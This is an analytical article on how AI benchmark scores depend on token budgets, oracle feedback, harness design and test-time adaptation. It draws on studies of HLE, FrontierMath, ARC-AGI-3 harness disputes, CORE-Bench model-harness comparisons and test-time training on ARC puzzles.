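Models don't always use all the tokens that a high cap allows. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended well before the budget ran out because the model kept repeating its answer. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that several agents on PostTrainBench stop after two to four hours, although they have 10 hours to improve a small model. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model stopped early, and a harness that made it continue could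 produce a different curve.

### Help that a user may not have

The biggest reservation about the study is that the gains on HLE were smaller without the oracle, which told the model whether each answer was correct. Letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and only 9.3 without it. The gain beyond the typical budget was 15.5 ± 12.3 points with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without. Automatic tests or a proof checker can supply this kind of feedback, but people who ask a model an expert question usually can't tell it whether its answer is right.

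The FrontierMath score rose by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it, so the gain hardly depended on feedback. The sample is small, but this makes FrontierMath better evidence that working longer helps by itself.

Scoring a model by its best answer also helps it, even in runs without feedback, because a real user who receives six different answers has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

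HealthBench has a further problem because a language model grades the answers. When the team checked the grader's marks against those of two stronger models, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. Such errors inflate the score when a run keeps its highest mark. McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel out because they go equally in both directions, but this applies only when marks are averaged. If a model submits three equally good answers and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the highest mark will on average be about 0.2 too high. The errors cluster by question, so the real inflation is probably smaller. HLE doesn't have this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

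### One long run or several short ones

A system can spend a budget serially, in one long run that builds on its earlier work, or in parallel, on several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each got a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, which is pass@10 at an equal total budget:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
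| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

For the same models, the curves for one long run and several shorter runs cross. Below the budgets in the last column, one long run does better, because a tenth of the budget isn't enough to get far with a job such as repairing a large program. HLE questions take less work, so starting again helps more than rechecking the old answer even at fairly small budgets.

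The newest models gained least from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even at the full 10 million tokens. A user without a way to check answers would gain less from parallel runs than these pass@10 figures show.

The main argument for parallel runs is that they save time. Ten runs can go on at once, while a model has to write one long line of reasoning in order. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs that relied on heavy computation during play, describes parallel methods as faster but less compute-efficient in his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026).

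### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues separate three of the reasons a newer model's curve can be higher than an older model's. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve the tasks within its reach. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

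Suppose an old model can solve 40 of 100 tasks, each in half of its runs. Its average success rate is 20%, ignoring lucky successes on the other 60. If its successor can solve 70 tasks, each in 80% of runs, its rate is 56%. Improving only the old model's efficiency would leave its final rate at 20% but shift the curve of success rate against compute to the left, because each success would take less compute.

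The study estimated each component by regression, with adjustments for how hard the tasks were. Converted into the difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty, the estimates are:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
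| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| HLE | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both improved most on the harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That is fair for FrontierMath and HLE, but using a quarter of the tokens on cybersecurity tasks is also a large improvement, and there is no obvious way to compare it with a 49-point gain in reach.

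Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, and this could hide gains in efficiency. When the team repeated the analysis on only the tasks every model could solve, the savings remained on all four benchmarks that had shown them, though the saving on capture-the-flag tasks shrank to about 60%. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few to analyse.

The averages also don't show the tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. AISI found that these make up roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

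### Large budgets and fixed budgets

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Brown argues that scores at a single fixed compute budget obscure what models can do and hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute instead. His lecture slides discuss safety tests, which check whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example through a cyberattack. He says evaluators typically run these tests for less than $100, while a determined state could spend $10 million. He also sees expensive runs as an early warning of what models will soon be able to do cheaply.

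AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million.

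A fixed token cap affects long tasks the most. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a person would need, although with a lot of variation. On long tasks, an evaluator may therefore mistake running out of tokens for a lack of ability.

The same finding means that a rising curve doesn't necessarily show that more compute helps on any given task. If half the tasks in a benchmark need 100,000 tokens and half need 5 million, a system that always succeeds when it has enough tokens will go from 50% to 100% as the cap rises, but the extra tokens never improve its chances on a task it already had room to finish. A curve for a whole benchmark mixes this effect with true inference scaling, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes as doing better by spending more relative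 to what a person would cost on the same task.

AISI itself uses a fixed budget for its best-known trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, and says that this understates what models can do. The cap also keeps the test difficult enough to be useful, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

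But the rate of progress also depends on the cap. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It later found that, for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed budget allows a fair comparison at that budget, but, as systems A and B show, the results may be of little help in predicting those at a larger one.

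McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. This gives both sides most of what they want, because the resulting curve includes the score at every fixed budget up to its cap. Expense is still an objection. In AISI's earlier study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can easily afford that, but a university group might not be able to. Brown's concern is harder to address, because if a model can work for months, the only sure way to learn what it will do after a month is to run it for that long.

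Evaluators would like to predict scores at large compute budgets from scores at small ones, and AISI is working on methods. Extrapolating from a trend is risky, though. System A gained 15 points between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. If it had gained as much from each further tenfold increase, it would have scored 85% at 10 million tokens, but it scored 60%. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period he examined, although that number was generally higher in later periods. His data mostly compare different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, so they are weaker evidence than a test that varies one model's budget.

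For now, readers often can't tell which point on the curve a published score represents. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 model announcements, leaderboards, papers and other sources that reported results or test conditions for their seven benchmarks. They found no token limit in 42 of them.

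## What the software around the model contributes

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in their main experiment in the same harness, so their score curves can be used to compare the models but not to measure how much the harness contributed. It can contribute a lot, because a language model keeps no memory between requests. In a task with many steps, the model's only information about earlier steps is the record the harness sends it.

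The record can include the model's earlier replies, the results of its actions and the private reasoning that many models write before replying. When the record grows too long, the harness can drop the oldest part or have the model summarise it, which developers call compaction. A harness can also supply task-specific instructions and tools, such as a place to run code.

### Crossing models with harnesses

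To find out how much of a score comes from the harness, an evaluator can test several models with several harnesses and compare all the combinations. Take two imaginary models and two harnesses:

| | Plain harness | Harness with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 30% | 50% |
| Model Q | 40% | 90% |

Tools are worth 20 points to P and 50 points to Q. Statisticians call the difference between these gains, 30 points, an interaction.

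Suppose a developer switches from P in the plain harness to Q with tools, and the score rises from 30% to 90%. Counting the model change first attributes 10 points to the model and 50 to the harness. Counting the harness change first attributes 40 points to the model and 20 to the harness. Neither order is more correct. If Q had scored 60% with tools, the interaction would be zero, and either order would attribute 10 points to the model and 20 to the harness.

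The 30% and the 90% alone can't show that there was an interaction. Published results often leave out the other two cells, and that omission caused much of the trouble over ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

### ARC Prize's minimal harness

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it tested every model with the same minimal harness and no tools. ARC Prize told each model in a short prompt that it was playing a game, that the goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. A model could therefore leave notes for itself, but only in its visible reply.

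ARC Prize wanted to exclude two kinds of special preparation, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls task-specific and domain-specific overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular games. To demonstrate it, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example with a harness that contains strategies for them. A high score would then partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers.

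The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI shouldn't need special help either.

Every model scored below 1% at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their successors' scores as 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%.

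### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July, OpenAI argued that the official harness had limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff looked through the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

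OpenAI wrote its own version of the harness using two settings of its API, the service through which developers send requests to its models. One setting kept the model's reasoning between turns, and the other used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.) These results are for both settings together, so they don't show how much each helped.

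The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores came from different games as well as different harnesses, because Opus 5 was scored in the official test on the semi-private games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Chollet was more flexible and accepted general-purpose API settings that are available to every customer and that OpenAI had not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clear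 to readers. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In its standard harness, all models get the same interface and decide for themselves which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features that a provider has designed for its own models. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published semi-private scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort:

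| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best run with the adapter also cost about $7,000 less than the best run with the standard harness. On the games the model solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter cut token use by 49%.

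TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the row for the "none" reasoning setting. At that setting, Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. This casts doubt on the idea that retained reasoning was the main cause of the improvement. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, there was nothing to retain, and the gain of over 61 points in that row must have come from compaction or some other feature of the adapter. An ablation that switched on one feature at a time could settle this, but ARC Prize's table has only the two complete harnesses.

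Reasoning effort appears to make almost no difference with the adapter, but that may be only because the scores are so close to 100% that they can't differ much.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits it did in its own launch coverage. The 92-point difference reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement is about 55 points, which is still very large.

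### The November scores

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026). This result also came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

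Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% with the standard harness. ARC Prize lists it at 97.72%, presumably with Anthropic's adapter. That makes it possible to fill in most of a crossed table:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no semi-private score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
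| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapters. The 2-point difference is small, and each figure comes from a single run, but the standard harness clearly lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score more than Fable 5.2's.

ARC Prize's current testing policy is to report results from the two harnesses separately and label them. But its general list of results gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and doesn't name the harness. On that list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 99.09%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.44% and xAI's Grok 4.7 has 10.05%. Someone who reads only the list can't tell how much of these differences is due to the models.

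### Whether retained reasoning belongs to the model

OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning. They have this access during training, in ChatGPT and in the coding agent Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions that most users will never create. One could add that human testers remember why they made their last move. The two settings contain no information about the games, and any developer can switch them on.

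ARC Prize prefers the standard harness because it allows a direct comparison between companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. The notes in the standard harness are visible, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning the adapter preserves.

TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. The objection is weak for features that come with the model's API, and TNW itself notes that any developer can use them. As a further safeguard, ARC Prize's policy is to test only commercial APIs that bring in over $10 million a month. It reasons that companies with so many customers are under pressure to build things that work beyond a benchmark.

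OpenAI seems to be right about retained reasoning. A single interface doesn't suit every model equally, and the standard harness favours models that happen to write good notes in their visible replies. That skill is worth measuring, but it is narrower than playing unfamiliar games well. Compaction is harder to classify, because a harness could do it for any model.

The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique that researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. ARC Prize expects other good harness ideas to end up inside models too. A score once credited to a model and its harness will then be credited to the model alone, even though the system may work in much the same way.

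### Harnesses built for the test

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried these harnesses on all the public games, most of which the researchers had not seen. One harness, built by a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and reorganise the history of its moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 and 0.0% on BP35. Without it, the model scored 0.0% on both.

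The Decoder's launch article describes this as success on a known environment and failure on an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly concludes that the performance of such harnesses on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. But TR87 is not among the three games for which the researchers built their harnesses. If they had not seen it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. Such uneven results are a good reason to distrust a score from a few chosen games, but they don't show that the harness was useless on other games.

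More general tools later scored much higher. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in the official test. Strands Agents makes an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its harness saves the current grid and a log of every move as files, and lets the model search them and run programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. The published code appears to start a new conversation each time the model has to plan more moves, so the files replace retained reasoning.

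The 99.95% and 30.16% scores come from different sets of games. Strands Agents used 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and anyone can study the public games in advance. But in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public and semi-private sets differed by less than 6 points, so the choice of games probably explains little of the 70-point gap.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, the research harness that Strands Agents based its own harness on. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

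### Four harnesses on CORE-Bench

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses on more ordinary work, using CORE-Bench. This benchmark gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to run the code and report a particular result, such as an accuracy value or which group is highest in a figure. The agent gets the project's README file but has to install the right software and find the right script.

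The study used a corrected version with 39 tasks, of which 16 come from medical science, 13 from computer science and 10 from social science. The team had read agents' logs to find faulty tasks and tasks with shortcuts. It ran three models in three harnesses each. Codex CLI and Claude Code are the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenCode is an open-source alternative, and CORE-Agent is an open-source harness based on Hugging Face's smolagents toolkit. The brackets give the reasoning setting:

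| Model | Provider's own harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (medium) | 84.6% (high) | 51.3% (medium) |
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (on) | 82.1% (on) | 82.1% (off) |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (adaptive) | 82.1% (off) | 100% (off) |

GPT-5.4 scored almost 44 points higher in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning effort. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the harness isn't simply bad. A comparison only in CORE-Agent would put Opus 4.6 ahead by 49 points, but in OpenCode, GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5.

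The study has 39 tasks, each worth about 2.6 points, and one run per cell. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.4's highest and lowest scores, 83% to 99% and 36% to 66%, do not overlap, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but only two of them, and no others, in Codex CLI. On one of the 17 tasks that it passed only in Codex CLI, its CORE-Agent run ended after eight messages with an answer from an unrelated notebook. In Codex CLI, it took 56 messages to work through a problem with file locations and run the correct script. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 messages whether it passed or failed, so it apparently did not work longer on difficult tasks.

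Agents with the same accuracy also differed in cost. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort each solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Since the harness was the same, the saving came from the model and its settings. The harness also affects cost, because CORE-Agent does not cache repeated text, while Codex CLI caches it heavily with some models.

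### What went wrong in 56 failures

The team looked for the cause of every failure in ten runs of the benchmark, or 390 attempts. The runs were the nine in the table above and one more with Codex CLI:

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Ran out of time on repeated repairs | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
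| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Could not install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ran out of time on a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |

When agents failed in OpenCode, they mostly got stuck before they had an answer, while those that failed in CORE-Agent usually submitted a wrong one. The columns don't isolate the harness's effect, because GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, including at least seven of the 14 wrong calculations.

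Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks, so each must have solved six that the other failed. Both solved 26 others, and both failed the remaining one. Claude Code solved that task, so choosing the best harness for each task would have given this model a score of 100%.

Some of this disagreement may be luck. If every task had the same 82% chance of success, two independent runs in a single harness would also differ on 11 or 12 tasks. Repeated runs should agree more than that because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the team did not repeat these particular runs. The logs are better evidence that the harnesses matter, because they show the same model working in different ways.

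In Claude Code, for example, Opus 4.5 took 3% of its answers from an image of a figure, compared with 62% in CORE-Agent. For GPT-5.4, the share was 1% in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Answers read from a figure were correct 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent turned to the figure because it had abandoned the code or given up.

The harnesses also differed in how agents dealt with broken code. Agents chose to find and fix the cause of an error, rather than rewrite the program from scratch, 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. Agents that fixed the cause succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it isn't only because agents rewrote the hardest programs.

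### Why the two contributions do not separate

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and harness effects are "not cleanly separable". The harness limits which approaches the model can take to a problem, and the model determines how well it carries them out.

Time limits are a simple case. Claude Code allowed 45 minutes per task. On a task about the sharing of political news, Opus 4.6 avoided a troublesome software package and finished in 63 messages. Opus 4.5 spent most of its 262 messages installing packages and ran out of time, although it had already derived the right answer. It would have passed if it had been faster or had more time, so there is no fact about how much of its failure was due to the model and how much to the limit.

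The same model can be fast enough in one harness and too slow in another. On a different task, Opus 4.6 found a bug and calculated the correct value in Claude Code but ran out of time before submitting it. In OpenCode, it passed in only 35 messages.

Some behaviours stay with a model when the harness changes. On one task, Opus 4.6 calculated 0.4929241 in three harnesses and each time submitted 0.493, the rounded value from the figure's legend. Running each model in each harness helps identify such cases. A behaviour that a model shows in every harness probably comes from the model, while one that every model shows in the same harness is probably due to the harness. If neither pattern holds, the behaviour depends on the combination of model and harness, which is called an interaction.

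The study's comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the harness. CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task, nearly seven times the limit in the other harnesses, and the reasoning settings changed along with the harness in several rows. The extra time may have contributed to Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent. It can't explain the 44-point gap, because GPT-5.4 did worse in the harness that gave it more time.

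General-purpose harnesses can carry over to somewhat different work. The team also tested 12 configurations of Codex CLI on 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, and scores ranged from 84% to 100%. But the new tasks have the same structure as the old ones, so this is an easier test of transfer than a new ARC-AGI-3 game.

A small randomised experiment tested whether such an agent is useful to people. Five researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts reached the three-hour limit. The participants had also helped write the study, and they knew when they had help.

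Even the name of a harness may not identify it well enough, because versions of the same harness can produce different scores. With GPT-5.1, version 0.122 of Codex CLI was about 40% more accurate than version 0.130.0. In the newer version, the model ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens. A developer who updated the software between two tests could easily have wrongly concluded that the model had got worse.

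## Adaptation to the test task at test time

The harnesses described so far don't change the model's weights, but some systems use the examples in a test puzzle to update them. Test-time adaptation means changing a system, or its working answer, in response to the particular test task before giving the final answer. ARC puzzles suit it well because each one comes with demonstration pairs.

Test-time training updates the model's weights on those pairs. A refinement loop drafts an answer, or a rule for producing one, then checks and revises the draft, often many times. A third method is to have the model solve rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of the same puzzle, undo each change in its answers, and submit the most common grid. Strong systems often combine all three.

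### Preparation and contamination

Suppose tomorrow's test includes a puzzle in which coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. A system could benefit from any of the following:

| Practice | When | What the system uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary preparation | Before the test | Other puzzles in the same format |
| Contamination | Before the test | This puzzle, perhaps with its answer |
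| Test-time training | During the test | This puzzle's demonstration pairs, to update weights |
| Refinement loop | During the test | The demonstration pairs, to check drafts |
| Voting over altered copies | During the test | The model's own answers to each copy |

Test-time training differs from contamination, although both involve training on material from the test. A system that trains on the demonstration pairs uses only what every test-taker is given, and it can do the same with the next puzzle. A contaminated model has information that other test-takers lack, an advantage that disappears on a new puzzle.

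If a developer repeatedly trains a model on the demonstration pairs from public test puzzles, looks at the score and adjusts the settings, the settings will partly fit those particular puzzles, even though the model has never seen a test answer. Running the unchanged system on hidden puzzles is the obvious way to check for this.

Preparation usually involves far more data than adaptation. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, note that NVARC, the system that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples before the test. When they trained the released model further on 1,920 real task records, its average score on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. Adding up to 95,993 synthetic puzzles did not raise the score further. Scores from identical runs of this system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so comparing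 one run before the further training with one run after it could easily have hidden the gain or shown a false one.

### Test-time training on one puzzle

Take the falling-cells puzzle, and say it has three demonstration pairs and uses four colours. A system of the kind that won in 2024 and 2025 would work roughly like this:

1. **Write the grids as text.** The model starts with the weights it has from its preparation, so it already knows the format and many typical rules.
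2. **Make practice puzzles.** The system hides the output of one demonstration pair and treats that pair as the test, with the other two as demonstrations. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
3. **Make altered copies.** A grid has eight orientations, counting reflections, and there are 5,040 ways to assign four of the ten colours. That makes 120,960 possible practice puzzles, of which the system uses a small share. A quarter turn clockwise changes "fall down" into "slide left", but every grid in that copy turns the same way, so the copy still has one consistent rule.
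4. **Update the weights.** The model predicts a hidden output, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct grid more likely. NVARC uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With NVARC's setting of 256, B has 4,096 rows and 256 columns and A has the reverse, so the two hold only 2.1 million.
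5. **Search for candidate answers.** The model builds the real test output piece by piece and abandons any partial grid whose probability drops below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10% and the model gives a blue first cell a probability of 5%, the search never looks at grids that begin with blue.
6. **Rank the candidates.** The model estimates each candidate's probability in several orientations. Suppose one grid gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and another gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.02. Multiplying gives 0.10 for the first and 0.011 for the second, so the first ranks higher even though the second looked better in two of the three views.
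7. **Submit and reset.** The system submits its two best grids, discards the correction and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

Akyürek and colleagues, whose work Nguyen and Trinh summarise, showed that training on practice puzzles made this way improves accuracy on ARC. The search and ranking come from the ARChitects, the team whose system scored 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Everything has to run within the competition's limit of four graphics chips for 12 hours, which is 12 chip-minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks.

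The weight update would work on any task that comes with examples. The altered copies, however, depend on the designers' knowledge that ARC rules usually still hold when the examples are rotated or recoloured. Rotating the examples would cause errors in a system for reading handwritten digits, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

### Refinement loops

ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops the central theme of that year's competition. It defined them as any process that repeatedly improves a program using a feedback signal. Test-time training fits this definition, with the model's weights as the program.

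In the more familiar kind of loop, a person can read the program. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a system that writes plain English instructions for turning each input grid into its output. A second model follows those instructions on the demonstration pairs, and the system revises the instructions that worked best. Berman's earlier system wrote Python functions, which are easier to test because they do the same thing every time, but the rules of ARC-AGI-2 often led to long and brittle code. English is more flexible, but a good instruction can presumably fail because the second model misreads it.

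The demonstration pairs are a weaker check than the oracle in pass@k, because a program can fit every demonstration and still fail on the test grid. For example, if every demonstration has a gap of two rows under each coloured cell, then "move each cell down two rows" fits them all but fails if the test grid has a gap of three. Nguyen and Trinh still found that programs that passed this check were a precise source of second answers.

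Loops can also be expensive. According to ARC Prize, Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $30 per task, while the model alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Each additional task the loop solved therefore cost roughly $130, compared with $2.61 per solved task for the model alone.

ARC Prize also counts a model's private reasoning as a refinement loop when the model checks and corrects itself. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, and both solved it. By this broad definition, almost every strong system has a refinement loop, so the label is little help in working out where a score came from without an ablation.

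### Taking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model apart

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and credited its architecture, in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on hidden tasks and then removed or replaced its components.

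HRM scored 32% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, 9 points lower than on the public tasks. Part of that gap is probably due to the public tasks being easier, and part could be chance, since the gap is less than two standard errors. ARC Prize reasoned that a model overfitted to the public tasks might have scored about 10% or lower. The 32% score is good evidence that HRM can solve puzzles its developers had never seen, though milder overfitting to the public tasks could still account for a few points of the gap. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

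When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a single input grid and a puzzle identifier, which is a code for the puzzle and for any rotation or recolouring applied to it. Unusually, it doesn't receive the demonstration pairs. It has to learn what each identifier means beforehand, by training on the demonstration pairs of both the test puzzles and other puzzles. To answer, it produces a draft grid and a signal to stop or continue. If the signal is to continue, it feeds the draft back in for another pass.

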